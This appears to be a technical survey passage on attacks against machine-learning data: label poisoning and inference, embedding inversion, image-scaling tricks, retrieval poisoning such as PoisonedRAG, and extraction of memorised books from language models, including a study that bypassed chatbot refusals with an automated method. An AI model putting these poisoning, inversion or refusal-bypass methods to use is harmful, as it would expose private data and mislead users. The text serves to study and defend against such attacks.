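The usual accuracy test includes none of these checks, and its score can stay almost the same while the votes get worse. With 10% of votes flipped at random, Wu's reward model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. More sensitive statistical tests detected the change, but they required several trained models or a dataset known to be clean.

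Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead limit the damage from false votes by removing the K pairs whose flips could change training most, or giving them less weight. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most in the model's features, so a developer can find them without knowing which votes are false. The drawback is that training loses informative honest votes, even if there was no attack. The developer also has to guess K, the largest number of votes an attacker might have flipped.

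### Labels as the secret part of a record

A label can also be the most private part of a record. Many people may know a patient's age and how far she walks each day, but few know her diagnosis. A shop's competitors may know who its customers are but not what they bought. (Labels can reveal their owner's policies too, and stolen labelling instructions would reveal them more directly.)

Changed labels matter when two organisations train a model together. Suppose a fitness company has activity records and a clinic has heart diagnoses for the same people. In vertical federated learning, each keeps its own records. For every patient, the company's part of the model computes a score and sends it to the clinic. The clinic compares the resulting prediction with the diagnosis and sends back a gradient, which the company's software uses to adjust its part of the model.

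The gradient can reveal the diagnosis. In the simplest arrangement, the clinic turns the score into a probability p that the patient is ill. The gradient is p − y, where y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. If p is 0.3, the company receives −0.7 for an ill patient and +0.3 for a healthy one, so it can tell the diagnosis from the sign alone. *LEA* (2026), a study of such attacks, calls this direct label inference.

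If the clinic adds further processing, the company receives a vector of numbers with no single sign. *LEA* also lists attacks that use the vector's length or direction. Length is informative when a disease is rare, because the model predicts that nearly everyone is healthy, so only the ill require a large correction.

Hiding the gradients isn't enough to protect the diagnoses. *LADSG* (2025) describes a passive attack in which the company uses its own part of the finished model, which has learned to pick out the patterns in the activity records that predict illness. The company adds a small classifier to this part and trains it on a few patients whose diagnoses it already knows. Earlier work that *LADSG* cites used 0.08% of the training labels for this step. In an active version of the attack, the company exaggerates its own updates during training so that the joint model relies more on its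 part.

Label differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single label. Take two training sets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's label. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-label differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the results would look almost the same whichever label the person had. The term δ is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail, and it is often zero.

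Randomised response is the simplest way to achieve this. With two classes, the clinic keeps each label with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. If e^ε is 3, it keeps 75% of labels and flips 25%. It does this once, before training, and computes every gradient using only the randomised labels, so the gradients have the same protection. Whatever the company does with them, its estimate of the odds that a patient is ill can rise by a factor of at most 3. If 1% of similar patients have the disease, the company's estimate of the probability that this patient has it can rise to no more than 2.9%.

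The guarantee covers only what her own label adds to the model. If activity records predict heart disease well, the model will still predict hers, because it learned the connection from other people's data. The guarantee doesn't protect the activity records, so it suits cases in which the other party already has them or they aren't sensitive. Accuracy usually suffers, especially for rare conditions, where healthy patients whose labels were randomly flipped can outnumber patients who are actually ill.

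The noise also makes poisoning harder to find. Once the clinic has flipped a quarter of the labels, an auditor who has only the randomised copy can't tell which wrong labels came from an attacker. The clinic needs to audit the original labels before adding the noise, and to keep them.

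## Text recovered from its numerical encoding

In the heart-disease example, the clinic kept its diagnoses and sent out only numbers computed from them, but the diagnoses could be recovered from those numbers. Companies run a similar risk with text. A company that wants to search its documents by meaning often sends only their embeddings to an outside firm that runs a vector database, a program for storing and comparing embeddings. The firm's server finds the stored embedding nearest to the query's embedding and returns its position in the list, which the company uses to look up the matching document.

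*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common implicit assumption that a store of embeddings is safe to share because it holds only numbers. On this view, an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording, so nobody can recover the text. If the assumption is wrong, and a company deletes its customers' letters but keeps the embeddings to minimize the personal data it holds, someone may still be able to recover the letters from the embeddings.

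### How an encoder places texts

An encoder, the program that computes an embedding, produces the same number of values whether the text is a short question or a full paragraph. GTR-base, a public encoder used in many of the experiments below, produces 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine similarity introduced earlier for matching pictures with captions:

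cos(a, b) = (a·b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers. The e-mail about the stolen card gets a = (2, 1, 2), "my debit card has gone missing" gets b = (2, 2, 1), and a question about mortgage rates gets c = (−1, 2, 2). All three have length 3, so

cos(a, b) = (4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89

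cos(a, c) = (−2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

and a search for messages like the first returns the debit card before the mortgage. Only direction matters. If the encoder had given the first e-mail (4, 2, 4), both results would be the same.

A list of 768 numbers is large enough to hold a fifteen-word message, though a list of three is not. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 480 bits, and 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold more than 12,000. Experiments are needed to show whether the numbers actually preserve the wording and whether anyone can recover it.

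### Guess, re-embed, compare, correct

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called Vec2Text. The attacker has a stolen embedding e and can send texts to φ, the encoder that produced it, for example by paying for the same commercial service. The attacker then searches for the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e).

The attacker can't try every text, so he first trains a language model to guess a text from its embedding. Training examples are cheap because he can embed any public text. At 2023 prices, embedding five million 70-token passages with OpenAI would have cost $35. The first guess is usually on the right subject but almost never exact. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the embedding he is trying to decode. A second model, the corrector, takes the text of the guess, both embeddings and the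 difference between them, and writes a better guess. He repeats the process up to 50 times in these experiments.

One hidden text was a line about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had his name and country right but the wrong birthday and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right month and year and scored 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original and scored 1.00. At that score, an attacker who has never seen the text can be confident of having recovered it, because different texts very rarely share an embedding.

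In one comparison, the full loop recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that revised its guesses without re-embedding them recovered 4.2%. The best results came from keeping several candidate corrections in each round and continuing from those nearest the target. The last column gives the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, out of 100.

| Encoder | Texts | Average length | Recovered exactly | Overlap |
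|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

Exact recovery drops quickly as texts get longer, and 32 tokens are only about 24 words. On unfamiliar collections with texts of around 128 tokens, the overlap between recovered and original text was between 51 and 65. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer, although companies commonly embed longer passages.

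Text recovered imperfectly from an embedding can still reveal sensitive details such as names. Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The public release has no names, so they used a version with invented ones, cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Using models trained on Wikipedia, they recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. Many of the inexact recoveries were close to the original. In one, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson" and the rest of the note was roughly right.

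Newer commercial encoders don't seem any safer. Elaasar and Lopes attacked texts of 60 to 80 characters, using at most five rounds of search with one candidate in each. From text-embedding-3-small they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages exactly, ignoring capitalization. From the older GTR-base they recovered 14.8%, 11.1% and 9.0%. These rates are far below the 92% in the table, probably in large part because the search was shorter. The health prompts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and an inversion model may easily guess stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well it would guess without the embedding. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took them about two and a half days on five graphics processors, well within a criminal group's means.

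### Embeddings from an unknown encoder

Vec2Text needs access to the encoder that produced the embeddings and many examples of its output, but later attacks need less. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a corrector that the attacker trains once, on their own encoder, and can then use against others. The paper suggests that these include encoders that did not exist when the corrector was trained. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two more attacks. In ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator on their own encoder and learns a matrix that converts a small number of leaked embeddings into that encoder's format. Zero2Text needs no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and a regression that improves during the attack converts between the attacker's and the victim's embedding formats. Both ALGEN and Zero2Text still send texts to the victim's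 encoder, so keeping that encoder private might stop them.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) removed that requirement too. The attacker has a large set of embeddings from an encoder he can neither identify nor query, and knows only what kind of data they represent, such as English text.

The numbers from two encoders are not directly comparable. For the same text, the embeddings from GTR-base and GTE, another public encoder, have an average cosine similarity of 0.04. But both encoders represent the relations between texts in much the same way. Each places a text about a stolen card near one about a missing card and far from one about a mortgage. The two sets of embeddings therefore form clouds of points with similar shapes but different orientations. A method called vec2vec learns to align the clouds without knowing which points represent the same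 text.

It trains a translator F from the unknown format to the known one and a translator G for the way back. A separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and F improves until it can't. That alone would allow F to turn a letter about a card into a perfectly genuine-looking embedding of a recipe. Two further conditions prevent this:

G(F(u)) ≈ u, so a round trip returns to the start

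F(uᵢ)·F(uⱼ) ≈ uᵢ·uⱼ, so two texts are about as similar after translation as before

When the team dropped either condition, the translations matched the right texts no better than chance.

Each training run used a million embeddings from each encoder, with different texts for each encoder. Jha and colleagues tested the method by mixing the correct embedding with thousands of others and checking whether it was closest to the translation. Across twenty pairings of five text encoders, the correct embedding was closest between 82% and 100% of the time on text similar to the training data. The method was much less reliable on hospital records, where the rate ranged from 1% to 60% for encoders built on different base models.

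The attacker also recovers much vaguer text than with Vec2Text. The team ran an existing inversion method on the translated embeddings of 50 e-mails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and asked GPT-4o whether each output revealed anything about the original. For the best pairing, GPT-4o judged that 80% did. This measure is lenient, since an expense report awaiting approval, for instance, became a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. For hospital records, the team listed the ten most likely conditions out of 2,673. With different base models, the list included a correct condition for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation.

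The attacker also needs a lot of embeddings. With 10,000 from the unknown encoder, a translated embedding was closest to its correct match only 1% of the time, but with 50,000 this rose to 81%. A small firm's archive may be too small to translate, but a bank's probably isn't. Many attackers could skip translation, since practitioners tend to rely on the same few encoders, as Morris and colleagues point out.

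### Noise, scrambling and encryption

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to each number in an embedding:

φ′(x) = φ(x) + λε

where ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve and λ sets their size. Morris and colleagues measured what this does to both search and reconstruction with GTR-base. Their search score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BLEU measures how many word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

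| Noise λ | Search score | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 ruined most reconstructions and lowered search quality by only 2%, but the attack in this test had trained on clean embeddings. Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker might adapt to the noise.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents the adapted attack. Vec2Text struggles partly because the protected encoder also adds fresh noise to every guess. Its corrector works from the difference between target and guess, which now contains noise from both. With noise of 0.01 on each of 768 numbers, the noise in one encoding has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39. Once a guess is nearly right, the corrector is mostly responding to noise.

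Their solution is a denoiser h, a network that moves a noisy embedding y back towards the clean one, z. The obvious way to train it is to reduce the error ‖h(y) − z‖², but the attacker never has z. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a result from statistics, gives him a quantity with the same average that uses only noisy data:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the noise level, d is the number of values in an embedding, and div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The first term keeps the output close to what the attacker observed, and the second penalises a denoiser that passes the noise through to its output. An attacker who doesn't know σ can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

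With noise of 0.01 added to GTR-base embeddings, the attack by Wang and colleagues scored a BLEU of 49. Vec2Text retrained on noisy embeddings scored 19, while Vec2Text scored 63 on embeddings without noise. Doubling the noise only lowered the new attack's score to 40. The attack assumes that the attacker can query the noisy encoder. Blocking those queries would achieve little if the underlying encoder is public, because the attacker could add the same kind of noise himself. A defender can't keep raising the noise either, because search stops working by the time the noise reaches 0.1.

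Choosing where to put the noise helps somewhat. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), a targeted method reduced leakage from 60% to 19% on a sentence-similarity test, but it also lowered the task score from 74% to 65%.

Other defences scramble the embeddings with a secret key but still allow comparisons. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying them all by a secret number gives no protection, because an attacker can rescale every embedding to length 1. A secret rotation T is better and doesn't affect search quality, since (Ta)·(Tb) = a·b. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested one on "soft-deleted" embeddings, which a database marks as deleted but leaves in storage. The rotation lowered a score for overlap with the original text from 0.207 to 0.073, but the score rose to 0.215 once the attacker reversed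 the rotation with the key, which he could take from the server's configuration files. An attacker without the key might still recover text. Rotated embeddings are in effect the output of an unknown encoder with every similarity intact, so vec2vec would probably work on them, given enough embeddings.

Schemes that also alter the distances report better results. The one in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) reduced BLEU from 83 to 12 and added 15 milliseconds to a batch of 128 queries. Stronger privacy means retrieving more documents, however, which can make the answers less precise. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports a fall from 52 to below 3, with about a 1% loss of retrieval accuracy. These figures deserve some caution, because noise looked just as good until somebody designed an attack for it. Forged queries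 are a separate danger from reconstruction. According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), an attacker who learns a secret transformation well enough can produce valid queries without recovering any original embeddings.

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), a clinician encrypts her query and the provider scores its documents against it without seeing it. This protects her query but not the documents, which the provider holds unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption is also slow, and *GoldenRetriever* (2026) tests its encrypted search only on small sets of documents because of the computation required.

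*Spruce* (2026) describes a faster private search method that splits the data between two servers whose operators must not collude. It took 0.06 to 1.1 seconds per query, compared with 1.4 to 22 seconds for two earlier private search systems on the same machine. Spruce is faster because it searches only about a fifth of the collection, and it kept 94% to 97% of search quality. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* notes that even encrypted search can leak information through the pattern of records a server accesses.

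Limiting access to embeddings does not affect search quality. Morris and colleagues conclude that organisations should protect embeddings as they would the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend matching access controls and retention periods. A company therefore shouldn't give its embeddings to a firm it wouldn't trust with the documents.

### InstaHide and training on hidden images

Researchers have also tried to encode data so that an outsider can train a model on it without being able to see the original. InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, was meant to do this for images. It blends each private image with several others and then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values. The blended images look like coloured static, but a model trained on enough of them still learns to classify ordinary pictures.

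*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed practical attacks on InstaHide, which blends each private image with other images and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Flipping signs hides less than it appears to, because the size of each value doesn't change and an attacker can ignore the sign. Each private image also goes into several blends, so the attacker can look for blends that share an image and work out what that image is.

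There is also a proof that encodings of this kind can't meet a stronger definition of privacy. Suppose an ordinary training algorithm receives only encoded scans and learns to tell tumours from healthy tissue. An attacker with the same encoded scans can run the same algorithm and learn the difference too. An encoding that revealed nothing would therefore be useless for training. A useful encoding may still prevent anyone from rebuilding the pictures, but its designer has to say exactly what stays hidden. The proof concerns ordinary training algorithms. Developers can instead change the algorithm, for instance by adding noise during training to achieve differential privacy, and accept some loss of accuracy.

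### Pictures that change when software resizes them

Encoding can also threaten integrity. Most image models accept only small pictures of a fixed size, so software shrinks each photo first, while reviewers usually look at the full-size one. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) illustrates the weakness with a 4 × 4 pixel picture shrunk to 2 × 2. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies only four of the sixteen pixels. When the same method shrinks a photo from 1,000 pixels a side to 200, it uses one pixel in 25. An attacker who controls that 4% of the pixels controls the entire small picture, even if the rest of the photo shows something else.

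In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attacker adds a slight change Δ to a source image S. The result, A = S + Δ, must look like S at full size but become a different image T when scaled. In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person sees a sheep and the classifier receives a wolf.

For poisoning, this means a labeller can look at the photo, honestly label it "sheep", and so teach the model that a wolf is a sheep. An attacker can hide a backdoor trigger in the same way. Checksums don't detect either attack, because the file is exactly the one the labeller approved.

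Unlike inversion, image-scaling attacks have a fix that reduces performance only slightly. The attack works because some scaling methods don't use all pixels equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Area scaling averages every pixel in a block, so an attacker would have to change many more pixels, which would make the change visible. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, removed the threat in its tests and reduced performance by a couple of percent. Only some popular platforms were vulnerable by default. A developer can also show reviewers the shrunken version, since the model trains on that one.

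### Texts planted near a question

In a retrieval store, embeddings determine which documents a language model reads before it answers. Suppose the bank runs an assistant that searches its help pages, and customers ask it which number to call about a stolen card. A fraudster would want the assistant to give them his own number instead of the bank's.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text P must meet to produce a false answer. Its embedding must be among the k most similar to the question's, and a language model that reads P must give the false answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would always be among the top results, but it contains no answer. The paper therefore joins two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, where I makes the false answer convincing and S resembles the question closely enough to bring the embedding of the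 whole text near the question's.

In the stricter setting, the attacker couldn't read the store or query the language model or the encoder. The attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a collection based on real Google searches. Five other methods each achieved this for less than 70% of the questions.

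Five texts are less than 0.0002% of that store. As with the 250 documents in pretraining, a huge amount of clean text gave little protection, but the reason here is simpler. The search keeps only the top few results, so if it returns five texts, five planted ones can take every place. Each set targets one question, however, so corrupting a whole subject requires many more texts. The attacker also has to get them into the store, for example by editing a Wikipedia page that it copies, whereas in the scheme of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues he only needs to be able to contribute.

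Later attacks need even less material. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents one that uses a single text per question. *GuardRAG* (2026) lists others that combine planted documents with a trigger. An attacker who can tamper with the encoder can make it place any text that contains a rare word near a target they choose. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes this method and notes that existing attacks depend on knowing either the encoder or what users will ask. The questions users ask of a bank's help pages, for example, are not hard to guess.

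Defences have improved but are not yet convincing. Zou and colleagues found that neither rephrasing the questions nor filtering out unnatural-looking text was enough. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of thirteen attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its filter has the model answer again with each retrieved passage left out in turn, and treats a passage as suspicious if the answer changes a lot without it. In the paper's own tests, measured attack success fell to zero and retrieval stayed close to its normal quality. This should work well against a single planted text among honest ones. But if all five retrieved passages are planted and agree with each other, leaving one out should hardly change the answer. The filter might also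 reject an honest passage that is the only one with the right answer. It also needs an extra model call for every passage, which the filter in *GuardRAG* avoids.

The bank can also restrict who may add documents to the store. That is easy for help pages written by its own staff, but if the assistant also searches past correspondence, anyone who can send the bank an e-mail can plant a document there.

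## Training text recovered from the finished model

An attacker who can't reach the bank's letters or their embeddings may still be able to query a model trained on them. Developers usually keep training text private and let the public use the model, but a language model can reproduce some of that text almost word for word.

Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when its weights encode it, and they use "extraction" for getting the model to output that passage. Extraction shows that the model memorised the passage, but a model may memorise passages that nobody manages to extract. Most of the evidence comes from published books, because a researcher needs the original to compare with the model's output.

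### Why a model keeps some passages word for word

Each time a language model trains on a passage, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token slightly more probable given the tokens before it. The model retains little of the wording of most passages, because training on millions of others changes the weights in different ways. If the same passage appears hundreds of times, the repeated adjustments reinforce each other, and the rest of the passage can become the most likely continuation of its opening. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) names duplication as a known cause of memorisation and cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

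*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that larger models memorise more of their training text. This is presumably because they have more weights in which to store detail. Longer prompts tend to recover more of the memorised text because fewer training texts match them. Thousands of letters begin "I am writing to complain", but after fifty words probably only one letter in the training set still matches.

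Repetition and model size make memorisation more likely, but they don't fully predict which passages a model will memorise. Two models of similar size can differ greatly in how much of the same book they memorise.

### The chance of producing a passage

A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The chance that it produces a whole passage is therefore a product. If c is the prompt and x₁ to x₅₀ are the next fifty tokens of the original, then

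P(x₁ … x₅₀ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x₅₀ | c, x₁ … x₄₉)

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, which prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with the remaining 50.

Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect on the result.

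| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 2 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.52% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

A single unexpected word can also make a passage unlikely to be generated in full. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 99% and one, perhaps part of an unusual surname, has a probability of 1%, the chance of generating the whole passage is 0.6%. A model may therefore assign high probability to nearly all the wording of a letter and still almost never produce the name in it.

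Someone who has the weights and the passage can compute this product directly, without generating any text, while an outsider who sees only the model's answers has to query the model repeatedly.

### Books in open-weight models

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training sequences from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some rare and sensitive ones. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT with a simple method that bypassed its training to answer prompts instead of continuing them. That training had made chatbots look safer. They didn't know what ChatGPT had trained on, so Nasr and colleagues counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of likely training text. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

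Studies of this kind mostly reported averages over random passages, which are a poor guide to any one document. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured individual books instead. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half the books at random. The rest included well-known titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

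The team applied the standard test throughout each book, starting a new passage every ten characters. For *The Great Gatsby* this gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the model would produce its second half at least once in a thousand attempts. "Coverage" is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

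| Model | Book | Chance ≥ 1% | Chance ≥ 10% | Chance ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

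Most models memorised little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% on average across random passages from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average therefore gives the owner of a particular document little assurance that it was not memorised.

Coverage also differed widely among models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6%. Prompt length also had a large effect for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

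Cooper and colleagues tested whether a good model can guess fifty tokens of ordinary prose it has not trained on, using four books published after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced only quotations that are common on the web.

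Each passage counted in coverage needs its own prompt of genuine text, so coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book. For Harry Potter, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words, had it search for the most probable continuation, and fed its output back in as the next prompt. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, inserted where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

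### Books in production models

Commercial chatbots have defences that a downloaded model lacks. Their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and separate software may block an answer that reproduces it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether whole books could be extracted despite these defences.

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, researchers tested four commercial models with thirteen books. They gave a model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known automated method to get around the refusals.

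Long outputs drift from the original in small ways, so the team allowed for minor differences. They matched the output to the book in order, joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded every block with fewer than 100 matching words. Their measure is the number of remaining matching words divided by the book's length. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

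| Model | Refused at first | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures show how much text could be recovered from each model, but they aren't a fair basis for ranking the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1's low score is also due more to its refusals than to how much text it had memorized. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the team recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

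Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of three other books (*1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*), but most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words. For a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, extraction failed at the first step on every model.

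GPT-4.1 produced no measurable copy of *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote a fluent imitation with the right characters and a similar plot, and only a comparison with the book showed that the wording was new. Someone trying to extract a private letter has no original to compare, so they may get a convincing complaint about a stolen card and be unable to tell whether any customer wrote it.

### How long a match has to be

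How much memorisation researchers report depends heavily on the shortest match they count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from commercial models after further training on other books. It counted every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs per excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper argues that this measure is invalid because five words such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance, and because the prompts contained detailed summaries that may have revealed the wording. He accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine.

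Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies, so he is defending his own field's standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. An experiment he led supports him, at least on short matches. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 newer ones. When the endings to be reproduced were ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of those from the training set, but the newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74%, and the implied false-positive rate was 0.04%. The one newer passage responsible for that rate turned out to have been in the training data.

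The same study separates what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically extract from it. It used a later Dan Brown novel to find how high a probability the model could give to similar text it had not seen. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹, and producing one of those at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 12.3% figure is the better guide for a bank worried about outsiders querying its model.

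### Was this text in the training set?

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether the model trained on a given item. The attacker already has the item, so he learns only one fact about it, but that fact can be sensitive. If a model trained only on letters from customers in debt, showing that a woman's letter was among them reveals that she was in debt.

The simplest test for whether a text was in the training data measures how well the model predicts it, since a model should better predict text it was trained on. Common phrases are also easy to predict, so a variant called Zlib divides the model's error by the text's compressed size. An attacker could use such a test to sort genuine letters from invented ones.

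Membership inference attacks, which test whether a text was in a model's training data, seemed to work on language models for several years, until other researchers examined how they had been evaluated. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as non-training items. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) pointed out that such groups can be separated by date alone. Its simple classifier, trained only on word counts and without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, which was far better than any published attack on that benchmark.

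Other work reached the same conclusion. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gave the tests older Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on. The tests still separated these articles from ones written after 2023, so they were detecting when an article was written, not whether the model had trained on it.

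A fair test of attacks that try to identify training text needs two groups of text that differ only in whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training, and compared text from before that point with text from after it. Because developers shuffle their data before training, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Six attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters did no better than chance, within statistical error.

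Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found a little more. They matched the two groups by wording, and by date and quality where they could, and checked that a word-count classifier could not tell them apart. The best of 18 attacks then reached an average AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, did as well as any. Much of this success came from curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed scores by up to 0.42, so the effect of poorly matched groups can still outweigh the real signal.

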